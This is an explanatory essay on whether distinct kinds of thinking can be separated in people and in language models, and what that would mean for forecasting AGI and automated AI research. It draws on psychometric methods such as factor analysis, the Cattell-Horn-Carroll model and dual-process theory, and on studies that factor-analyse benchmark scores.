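# Can Different Kinds of Thinking Be Separated in Ways That Help Forecast AI?

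## What would a distinction between kinds of thinking have to show to change an AI forecast?

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often rest on a claim about kinds of thinking. Some forecasters expect it late because they think present systems do one kind well, such as applying known methods, but lack another, such as finding new ones. Others expect it early because they think nothing important is missing. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that the central disagreement in the field is arguably whether present methods will suffice at larger scale or whether AI needs something fundamentally new.

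### What a timeline forecasts

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. People often give a single year, but a probability for each date is more informative. For example, someone who gives a 20% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040 has a median forecast of 2040, but also has reason to prepare for AI reaching the milestone by 2030.

The best-known milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the range of cognitive work, but definitions differ. Sarma and colleagues mostly mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Other definitions require the versatility of a well-educated adult, or performance equal to that of the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".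 People disagree about whether existing systems meet that definition. Around the start of 2026, the commentator Dean Ball said that Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, who writes on AI forecasting in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, replied that it did not.

Automation of AI research is a narrower target. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop devoted to it alone. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes counting AI research as fully automated if the leading AI company could fire its whole technical staff and its technical progress would slow by less than 25%, a threshold Cotra calls arbitrary. Some forecasters use an even narrower milestone, a "superhuman coder", which covers only the programming.

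Automating all work requires far more, because it includes jobs like nursing and plumbing and depends on employers actually using the machines. Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably affects society. In American manufacturing, productivity rose across the sector only two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. Software spreads faster, so that delay may not recur, but forecasts still need to treat these events separately. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for full automation of labor was 69 years later than the median date for machines that outperform people at every task.

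Lacking an ability can delay one of these milestones without delaying another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, lists household work by robots among the things that AI could not yet do. That gap delays the automation of all work, but it need not delay the automation of AI research, most of which happens on computers.

### How a language model works

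Most of the systems in this debate are language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict text. A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each connection between units has a number attached, called a weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe what happens in the transformer, the design behind current models:

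1. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One common scheme cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each piece with an identifying number.
2. The model converts each number into a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes what the token might mean.
3. A stack of layers revises the vectors in the light of the earlier text, through a mechanism called attention. The vector for "bat" may begin with features of both animals and sports, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier.
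4. The last layer assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure.

Training sets the weights. In the first stage, pre-training, an algorithm runs through an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. The usual penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, which is 0.69 if the model gave the right token 50% and 0.11 if it gave 90%. Anything the weights encode about grammar or chemistry is there because it improved the predictions, not because someone wrote the rules into the network.

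Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and produce answers that human raters prefer. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can grade easily and reliably, such as working out a sum with a known answer or writing software that has tests. The program grades the model's attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

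This training also improves the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so later steps can build on earlier ones. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately gave "sugar cube", while one that used a chain of thought checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and settled on the coffee bean.

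Two facts about how these models work often come up in arguments over dates. The first is that a model's weights stay fixed once training ends (Lin, 2026, *Six misconceptions about large language models*), so it does not keep learning from its users, although a product built around it can store notes or look things up. The second is that reinforcement learning of this sort works best where answers can be checked. The *International AI Safety Report* describes significant progress in mathematics, logic puzzles and structured science questions, where a program or a person can verify each step. This is a reason to expect uneven progress, but it does not show how uneven that progress will be.

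### Task, result and process

People who speak of a "kind of thinking" may be sorting by the task, the result or the process. When someone proves a theorem, the task is mathematical, the result is either new or already known, and the process may have been a search lasting months or an afternoon spent adapting a familiar argument.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of a leading AI company's researchers into six categories and over sixty tasks, and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. It doesn't describe how an AI system does any of the tasks.

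Marr (1982), a neuroscientist who studied vision, gave the classic account of why different processes can produce the same result. He used the example of a cash register, which can be described at three levels. The most abstract level is what the machine does and why. It adds, because addition fits our rules for a fair bill: the order of the goods should not change the total, and buying nothing should cost nothing. The next level is how it adds, including the numerals and procedure it uses. The lowest level is the physical device that carries out the procedure. The levels constrain one another only loosely. A child who adds two columns from right to left, carrying digits, may follow the same procedure as the register with different hardware, and another machine could reach the same total by another procedure.

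Marr used this to answer a popular objection of the time, that computers could not do what brains do because brains work in parallel and computers work one step at a time. He replied that any parallel program has a serial equivalent, so the difference is one of procedure and does not limit the tasks a computer can perform. The remark that a language model "just predicts the next token" can be answered the same way, because it describes how developers trained the model. As Lin points out, a finished product may treat the model's output as commands, run them, feed the results back to the model and continue, so the training objective alone does not determine what such a system can do.

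Inferring a humanlike process from a good result is also unreliable. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) compares people and language models on several language tasks and finds that the models approach or exceed human scores but process language in very different ways.

The process a system uses can still matter to a forecast, because it can affect results. Roman numerals represent the same numbers as Arabic ones but make multiplication very hard, and Marr noted that different procedures break down in different ways when pushed to their limits. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. A system shaped by text prediction can be expected to do better when the right answer is common in text, even on tasks where that should make no difference. When researchers had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, count the letters in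 a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, which is rarer in print. Those scores are out of date, but this is a good style of argument because it goes from a claim about process to a failure that anyone can look for.

A claim can become impossible to score if nobody takes that step. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, says that most experts agreed AI could not solve mathematical and scientific problems that need "novel insight". If the phrase means results that nobody had before, the claim about mathematics was out of date before the end of the year. If it means a particular way of reaching those results, a list of solved problems cannot show by itself whether the claim is true.

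### Separability, unequal progress and necessity

A distinction between two kinds of thinking can change the forecast date of an AI milestone only if the two kinds can be measured separately, they improve at different rates, and the milestone requires the slower one.

Separability is hard to establish because a test score reflects the test as well as the ability. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, its expression on a given occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that a single pass or failure does not settle whether the capacity is there. For example, language models used to miscount the r's in "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) attributes this error to the model receiving text in chunks, called tokens, rather than as separate letters, so the failure is poor evidence about its ability to reason.

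Keller and Eisenmann recount a subtler case about theory of mind, the ability to track what others believe. In a standard test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the question is what that person thinks is inside. GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, passed, but it often failed once the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent. These failures looked like proof that it had no grasp of belief. Many of them went away when other researchers spelled out that one can see through a transparent bag, so the test had partly measured knowledge of bags.

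High scores also mislead. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on a whole family of puzzles that require inferring an order from comparisons. Chains of thought and extra training raised the scores, but the models still failed substantially within the same elementary family. If researchers control for such things and never find one supposed kind of thinking without the other, the two are the same ability, and distinguishing them adds nothing to a forecast.

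Gains of ten points a year on one test and five on another show unequal progress only if a point means something comparable on both. Sarma and colleagues cite work in which apparently sudden leaps in ability became smooth improvement when researchers scored the probability of the right answer instead of marking answers right or wrong. If a forecaster finds that two abilities do improve at the same rate, they can treat one as trailing the other by a fixed delay and forecast both from a single trend.

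Whether AI needs a particular kind of thinking depends on the milestone, and sometimes on exactly how the milestone is defined. Cotra says AI has reached "parity" in a field when losing the AI systems would slow the field more than losing all the people in it, and "supremacy" when the field would speed up without the people. AI can reach parity in AI research while people are still better at important parts of the job, but this is much less likely with supremacy. A kind of thinking is also unnecessary if AI can reach the milestone another way, such as by trying a thousand mediocre ideas where a person would have one good one.

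AI that automates research without the slower ability might then invent a way to supply it. Sarma and colleagues describe an opposing position, that present systems may be unable to invent the designs that would succeed them because doing so takes the creative leaps they lack. On that view, the research itself requires the missing ability, so automating research would not be a way to get it.

### A worked example

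Suppose two abilities have scores out of 100, the milestone requires 100 on each ability it needs, and each score rises by a constant number of points a year. The wait for each ability is the number of points left divided by the yearly gain.

| | Score now | Gain per year | Years to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability A | 80 | 10 | 2 |
| Ability B | 30 | 5 | 14 |
| Average of the two | 55 | 7.5 | 6 |

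If the milestone needs only A, it arrives in 2 years. If it needs both, it arrives in 14, when the slower one, B, reaches 100. Extending the average in a straight line gives 6 years, which is wrong in either case because it lets A's progress beyond 100 make up for B's shortfall. After six years, A has been at 100 for four years and B is at 60, so the true average is 80. If B gained 10 a year like A, it would stay five years behind A, and the wait for both would be 7 years.

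Real forecasters do not know whether the milestone needs B. Say they put the chance at 40%. They also give A a 90% chance of arriving within five years, and both abilities together a 10% chance. If the need for B has no bearing on how fast either ability arrives, the chance of reaching the milestone within five years is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, or 58%.

The median date therefore falls within five years, even though the forecasters think it quite possible that the milestone needs an ability they expect to arrive late. A forecast that gave only a single year would not show that 36 points of the remaining 42% come from the case in which the milestone needs B, where the wait could be long.

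The same calculation shows which disagreements matter to the forecast. Raising the chance that the milestone needs B from 40% to 70% lowers the five-year figure from 58% to 34%. But if B is close behind A, with an 80% chance that both arrive in time, the figure stays between 80% and 90% however likely the milestone is to need B.

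## Can kinds of thinking be told apart in people?

Psychologists have been trying to separate mental abilities for more than a century, mainly by two methods. Factor analysis examines how test scores vary together across many people. Double dissociation compares what different patients lose after brain damage.

### Factor analysis

Factor analysis starts from correlations. A correlation of 1 between two tests means that people's scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they show no such tendency. Suppose a few thousand people take four tests, with these invented results:

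| | Vocabulary | General knowledge | Shape patterns | Number series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| General knowledge | 0.61 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Shape patterns | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Number series | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 1 |

All the correlations are positive, as they are for real tests. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that Charles Spearman reported in 1904 and psychologists call the positive manifold. The two verbal tests in the table also correlate more strongly with each other than with either reasoning test.

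A factor is a hypothetical variable that would produce such a pattern. A test's loading on a factor is the correlation between the two. If tests have only one factor in common, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. A general factor with a loading of 0.6 on all four tests would therefore produce correlations of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. That accounts for the correlation between any verbal test and any reasoning test, but leaves 0.61 − 0.36 = 0.25 unexplained between the two verbal tests and between the two reasoning tests. A verbal factor with loadings of 0.5 on the verbal tests accounts for their remaining 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5), and a reasoning factor does the same for the reasoning tests. These two are called group factors. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in a test's scores that goes with that factor. For vocabulary, 36% goes with the general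 factor and 25% with the verbal factor, while the other 39% is specific to that test or is error.

A model with no general factor also reproduces all the numbers in the table. In this model, the verbal tests load on one factor and the reasoning tests on another, with loadings of about 0.78, and the two factors correlate at 0.59. We therefore cannot tell from these data whether people have one general ability and two special ones, or just two abilities that tend to go together. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, quote the statistician David Bartholomew, who said that a general factor would produce the correlations between tests, but that another mechanism could have produced them.

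Factor analysis also misses anything that people do not differ in, because a score that never varies cannot correlate with anything.

### Double dissociation

A patient known as D.F. could not turn a card to match the angle of a slot, but could put the card through the slot when asked to mail it like a letter. This suggests that judging an angle and using it to guide the hand are separate abilities. But mailing the card may be easier, in which case someone with generally weakened vision would fail the matching task first.

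Patients with the opposite problem make that explanation much less plausible. People with optic ataxia, which follows damage to a different part of the brain, can often describe how an object is oriented but misdirect their hands when they reach for it. If one task were simply harder, no patient should fail the easier one and pass the harder one. Hans-Lukas Teuber named this pattern of opposite impairments double dissociation in 1955.

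A double dissociation is good evidence that neither ability wholly depends on the other. The abilities can still rely on some of the same things, as both of these tasks rely on working eyes. The inference also depends on the damage having removed something from an otherwise normal mind without reorganizing the rest.

The two methods can disagree without either being wrong. The lengths of people's left and right legs correlate almost perfectly, so a factor analysis of body measurements would find a single leg factor, yet a person can lose one leg in an accident and keep the other. Similarly, even if two mental abilities go together in nearly everyone, an injury might damage only one of them, and a mind that formed differently might have one without the other.

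### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model is the best-known list of abilities to come out of factor analysis. In the 1940s, Raymond Cattell divided general intelligence into fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems, and crystallized intelligence, the use of knowledge and skills already learned. Completing a pattern of shapes relies mostly on fluid intelligence, while defining a rare word relies mostly on crystallized intelligence. Scores on fluid tests typically start to fall in early adulthood, but vocabulary keeps growing for decades. This difference is better evidence that the two abilities are separate than correlations from a single year could be.

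John Horn extended Cattell's list, and John Carroll arranged abilities in three levels in a reanalysis of more than 460 datasets, published in 1993. According to *Age and Sex Invariance of the Woodcock-Johnson IV Tests of Cognitive Abilities*, the combined model has more than 70 narrow abilities, about ten broad ones above them, and general intelligence, or *g*, at the top. Besides fluid reasoning and crystallized knowledge, the broad abilities tests most often cover are short-term memory, processing speed, auditory processing, visual-spatial ability, and long-term storage and retrieval. Researchers have since based AI scores on this model.

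The name Cattell-Horn-Carroll suggests more agreement than there was. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, recalls that the test author Richard Woodcock proposed it in 1999 for convenience, and that Horn and Carroll both came to dislike what it implied. Horn thought *g* was only a statistical abstraction, while Carroll thought it might reflect something biological but admitted this was unproven. Cattell preferred several general capacities to one.

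Critics also call the evidence circular, because test authors designed the Woodcock-Johnson tests around the model and researchers then used data from those tests to support it. McGrew, who worked on the tests, considers this objection out of date. A later analysis of six test batteries, with over 3,900 people, supported the model's classification of 65 of 66 tests.

Even if the broad abilities are real, measuring them separately may not be worthwhile. McGrew, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures*, describe a long dispute about this in school psychology. One group of researchers finds that scores for broad abilities add almost no information beyond the overall score. Another finds that some of them help predict achievement in particular subjects even after allowing for *g*. Forecasters of AI face a similar problem, since a real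 division between abilities can predict little that an average would not.

### What is the general factor?

Everyone in this debate accepts the positive correlations but disagrees about what causes them. McGrew and colleagues compare *g* to horsepower, a single number that sums up how well an engine's parts work together but is not itself a part.

Spearman thought *g* was a real common cause, a kind of mental energy. Later candidates include processing speed, brain size and working memory, which is the capacity to hold information in mind and work on it. Van der Maas and colleagues agree that these factors matter a great deal, but point out that researchers have not generally accepted any of them as the single cause.

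In *Process Overlap Theory*, Kovacs and Conway (2016) explain the correlations without assuming a general ability. They propose that a test question requires several mental processes, some of which, such as controlling attention, matter in many kinds of task, while others matter only for, say, verbal ones. Burgoyne and colleagues (2022) explain that this produces both kinds of factor because all tests draw on the same pool of general processes, which makes their scores correlate, and verbal tests share further processes, which makes them cluster. But *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* stresses that no single process is necessary for every question. Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude that IQ is an index of specific abilities, not a measurement of something underlying them.

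In this theory, general processes can also be bottlenecks. According to *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, strength in one verbal process can make up for weakness in another, but nothing makes up for weakness in a general process that the task needs.

Older theories of this kind had trouble explaining some correlations between tests. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards look like nearly the same task, yet scores on them correlate only modestly, while some tests that look unrelated correlate highly. A possible explanation under process overlap theory is that repeating digits backwards demands more control of attention. *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016) argues that process overlap theory is compatible with g theory, which holds that there is a general factor.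 The two are close if a few attentional processes turn out to matter on almost all tests.

Van der Maas and colleagues propose instead that abilities help one another grow, which they call mutualism. A larger vocabulary may make it easier to learn to reason, for example, and better reasoning may make it easier to work out what new words mean. They compare the mind to a lake. If healthy lakes have cleaner water, more fish and more plants than unhealthy ones, a factor analysis would find a general lake factor, although the real explanation might be that each of these things supports the others. Their equation for the growth of an ability is

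dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, aᵢ sets how fast it grows, Kᵢ is the level it would reach alone, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps it. The sum covers all the other abilities. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, the ability's own limit plus the help it gets.

If two abilities help each other with M = 0.5, someone whose limits are both 6 ends up at 12 on each. Someone with limits of 9 and 6 ends up at 16 and 14, so the second ability is higher too, although its limit is the same. If the limits vary independently and by equal amounts across people, the final abilities correlate at 0.8 without any common cause.

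*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit and colleagues, 2017) tested this on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and better reasoners gained more vocabulary. Mutualism fitted these changes better than either a common cause or the theory that people invest fluid ability in acquiring knowledge. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) found the same pattern in 227 children aged 6 to 8. Both studies observed two abilities without running an experiment, so they do not rule out that a common cause also contributes.

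The reason abilities correlate matters for predicting progress. If they share a common cause, strengthening it should improve them all at once. If they rely on overlapping processes, improving one process helps only with the tasks that use it. If abilities support one another, as mutualism proposes, a gain in one gradually spreads to those it supports, so an ability that lags now may catch up.

### Fast and slow thinking

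The two-systems account, which Daniel Kahneman made famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, divides thinking into a fast, automatic and effortless process, like answering 2 + 2, and a slow, deliberate and tiring one, like multiplying 17 by 24. Taylor Lunt, who argues that language models lack a deep kind of thinking, says that the distinction between deep thinking and other thinking is different from this one.

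Some of the best evidence comes from experiments that set logic against belief. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, report how often people accepted four kinds of argument as valid:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

One of the invalid arguments went from "no addictive things are inexpensive" and "some cigarettes are inexpensive" to "some addictive things are not cigarettes". The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises allow every addictive thing to be an expensive cigarette. When people had to hurry, or to hold something else in memory, they reasoned less logically and relied more on belief. Evans and Stanovich argue that if the pressure had only made the task harder, people would have guessed more, which would have weakened the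 effect of belief as well as logic.

The account bundles many features together, and Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul objected in 2009 that these features do not reliably occur together. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Insidious Number Two*, go further, saying that nobody has shown that being conscious, intentional, controllable and effortful correlate with one another. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* relays some of their examples. A skilled typist types without consciously choosing each key, but never starts typing without meaning to. Another example is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Nearly everyone first thinks that the ball costs 10 cents, though the answer is 5. They cannot stop that thought from coming, but it comes only because they intend to solve the puzzle.

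Evans and Stanovich concede that the features often don't occur together, and have given up the term "systems". They still distinguish two types of process but define them more narrowly. Type 2 thinking requires working memory and lets people keep a supposition separate from what they believe, as when they imagine how a plan might fail. Type 1 processes run by themselves once something triggers them. Speed and accuracy usually differ between the types but don't define them, so a quick answer may be right and a careful one wrong.

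Melnikoff and Bargh reply that a defining feature with no reliable correlates predicts nothing, and that the defenders still describe Type 1 as fast and Type 2 as slow. The first point is too strong, because Evans and Stanovich do make predictions. For example, they predict that more intelligent people will do better on a logic puzzle in its abstract form, but will lose most of this advantage when a familiar setting makes the answer obvious. Experiments support this prediction.

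Other findings make it harder to separate kinds of thinking. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* reviews experiments in which people answer quickly and then get time to reconsider. Most of those who end with the analytical answer gave it the first time. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, told 128 people to decide either intuitively or deliberately. The instructions changed how long people took and how conscious the decision felt, but one process model accounted for both kinds of decision. Slow thinking may even consist largely of fast steps. Someone multiplying 17 by 24 may see at once that 10 × 24 is 240, hold that in memory and go on to 7 × 24. There is good evidence that tasks differ in how heavily they load working memory, but much weaker evidence for two separate kinds of thinking.

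### From people to machines

Most of these divisions come from comparing people, who share the same biology and grow up in broadly similar ways. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, point out that psychology still largely studies how the mind works in general separately from how individuals differ. A factor describes differences between individuals, so it need not correspond to a part of the mind or reappear in an artificial system.

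Tests can lose their meaning in the same way. How many digits a person can repeat backwards is a clue to how well they reason, because both tasks rely on working memory. It isn't a clue to how well a program reasons, because a simple program that can't reason can still reverse a million digits.

Human tests may also miss abilities that a machine lacks. They measure how well people memorize a list of words, but not whether people can keep learning from experience for years, because test designers assume everyone can. A language model's weights stay fixed after training, so an ability that all people share, and that therefore doesn't show up as a difference between them, could still be a bottleneck for AI.

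The methods used to study people transfer to AI more easily than the results do. Researchers can correlate scores across many AI systems without assuming they will find the same factors as in people. They can also look for dissociations by disabling chosen parts of a neural network, whereas psychologists have to study people who happen to have brain injuries.

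## Do separate abilities appear when AI systems are tested?

Factor analysis works on language models much as it does on people. The models are the test-takers, and the tests are benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, such as the grade-school math word problems in GSM8K. Nearly every study of this kind finds one large general factor, but results differ on whether there are other factors.

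### Early factor studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analyzed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variation. The researchers named them comprehension (33%), language modeling (31%) and reasoning (17%), based on the tasks most strongly associated with each. Language modeling here means predicting what comes next in ordinary text, such as a tweet. The statistical fit was poor, as expected with about as many tasks as models, but a method better suited to small samples grouped most of the tasks the same way.

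Larger models did better on all three factors. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modeling (−0.50). A single ability could not easily explain both results, which suggests that the abilities are separate. This is of little use to forecasters, however, because no milestone in the timeline debate depends on language modeling tasks such as predicting tweets.

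In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) used a much larger sample of 591 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They had excluded more than 3,000 others, mostly because they were near-copies. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores on 12 tests, compared with 40% to 50% in people. Ilić and Gignac had chosen the tests to represent four human abilities, but they found only one group factor, which combined specialized knowledge with reading and writing. Fluid reasoning did not form a separate factor.

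In 2024, Ruan and colleagues used this kind of analysis for prediction. An ordinary scaling law predicts a model's performance from its size. Kearns (2026) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that their "observational" scaling laws replace size with a few numbers that summarize the model's benchmark scores. Ruan and colleagues obtained these numbers by principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis that finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation. Kearns objects that the main component was still a stand-in for size.

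### The general factor in later studies

The general factor still appears with newer models and harder tests. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) finds a single general factor in scores from Hugging Face's public ranking of models, plus a remaining correlation between two tests that both rely on retrieving knowledge accurately. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) finds that one factor accounts for almost 70% of the variation, and that up to two more are larger than random data would produce.

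*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures for the abilities behind benchmark scores, using more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks. The structure with six unrelated abilities, one for each benchmark, fitted the correlations between scores worst. The researchers settled on a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. A benchmark's separate factor could be a real ability or a quirk of how that benchmark words its questions.

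Epoch AI's Capabilities Index treats capability as a single dimension, combining 41 benchmarks into one score for each model. To compare models released years apart, Epoch AI estimates how hard the benchmarks are from models that have taken several of them, and gives more credit for success on harder ones. It found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Knowing whether two tests share a category therefore adds surprisingly little to an estimate of how closely their scores are correlated.

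Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in benchmark scores that remains after removing the main dimension. In an earlier version of the data, with 39 benchmarks, the largest component captured about half the variation, and only one other component might have been more than noise. Models that scored high on this second component were good at operating computers and doing office tasks, but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

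The article suggests two explanations for the general dimension. In a "deep" world, one ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so strengthening it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers work on each separately. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's heavy investment in coding agents apparently did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

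The difference matters for forecasting. In a contingent world, an ability that nobody is working on could fall far behind, and a single index would not show the gap unless one of its benchmarks tested that ability.

### How a shared trend imitates a general ability

Newer models tend to be better at everything, which is enough to create a general factor by itself. In this invented example, four models come out in each of two years:

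| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Coding | 35 | 35 | 45 | 45 | 55 | 55 | 65 | 65 |
| Translation | 35 | 45 | 35 | 45 | 55 | 65 | 55 | 65 |

Within each year, a model that is good at coding is as likely to be bad at translation as good at it. But both averages rise by 20 points between the years, so the correlation across all eight models is 0.8.

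When every pair among k tests correlates at r, the largest component explains (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variation. Five tests like these, with r = 0.8, would give (1 + 4 × 0.8)/5 = 84%, even though the abilities are related only through the year.

Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the year's average from each score. Model A's coding score becomes −5 and model C's becomes +5, and the same happens in year 2. The correlation between coding and translation is now 0, and with five such tests each component would account for 20% of the variance. When release dates are spread over several years, researchers instead fit a line to each test's scores over time and analyze how far each model's score lies above or below it.

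*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied this correction to 19 models and five tests. Release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the test. After the correction, the share of variation explained by the largest component fell from 90% to 77%, so the shared trend explains part of the general factor but not most of it. Epoch AI also warns that correlations look higher when benchmarks cover long periods with few scores.

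In Krakauer's corrected data, some pairs of tests still correlated more strongly than others. The correlation was 0.90 between grade-school arithmetic and short programming exercises, and 0.86 between competition mathematics and graduate-level science, but only 0.47 between arithmetic and graduate-level science. Krakauer interprets this as a division between execution and reasoning, though it could also be a division between easy and hard tests.

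Another of Krakauer's results is weaker evidence of specialization than it looks. Removing the largest component left mostly negative correlations between the tests, averaging −0.24, which Krakauer takes as a sign of specialization hidden by the general factor. But all five tests had almost equal weights in that component, so removing it makes each model's remaining scores add up to nearly zero. A model that is above average on some tests then has to be below average on others. With five tests, this produces an average correlation of about −0.25 even if no model specializes in anything.

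The "fall" in Krakauer's title is the drop in the largest component's share, from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. Such specialization would be important, but the later group has only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm it.

Correcting for date does not remove differences in the systems' size, which Hardy and colleagues link to about 40% of the variation in scores. Kearns argues that the general factor in such data largely measures size, and proposes a statistical model in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores, with some measurement error. This model removed the dominant factor and predicted scores on new benchmarks better than the observational scaling laws did.

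But if larger networks acquire more of some general ability, correcting for size removes the effect researchers are looking for. Researchers cannot tell whether this is happening from the scores of existing models. A developer could get better evidence by training several models of the same size on different data, then checking whether the data that improved one ability also improved the others.

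### Rating what each question demands

A factor also depends on which models are in the sample. Factor analysis misses abilities that all test-takers share or all lack. The ADeLe Team, which develops an alternative method, points out that this is a bigger problem with AI than with people, because each generation of models is different.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, start by rating the test questions instead of the models, using 18 scales they define. Eleven scales cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes, both of which can make a question harder without requiring more ability. Written guides describe what a question demands at each level, from 0 up to 5 or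 more. GPT-4o used these guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and on a sample its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people.

The researchers then gave the questions to 15 models. For each scale, they plotted how often each model succeeded at each level of demand, leaving out questions with a higher level on any other scale. An ability of 4 means the model should solve about half the questions at level 4. Unlike a factor score, this number does not change when someone adds another model to the study.

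The scales can explain results that otherwise look contradictory. A small reasoning model from DeepSeek got 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy version of a benchmark called OlymMATH, and 13.3% on the hard version. People who saw only the first or only the last score might reach opposite conclusions about whether the model could reason. Its abilities on three reasoning scales were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question demands 2 or less on these scales, while a hard OlymMATH question demands about 4 and sometimes 5.

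Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to predict whether a model would get a question right. They measured accuracy by the chance that a randomly chosen question the model got right had a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen one it got wrong, so guessing gives 50%. The predictions reached 84% on new questions from familiar tasks, 81% on unfamiliar tasks and 75% on unfamiliar benchmarks. A language model trained on the text of the questions also reached 84% on familiar tasks, but fell to 79% on unfamiliar ones and much further on unfamiliar benchmarks.

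Predicting results on new tests supports a set of abilities better than finding a factor that fits old scores, but it does not show that there are 18 of them. Zhou and colleagues reported in their 2025 preprint that six of the scales could predict about as well as the full set, but in the published version they write that no subset came close.

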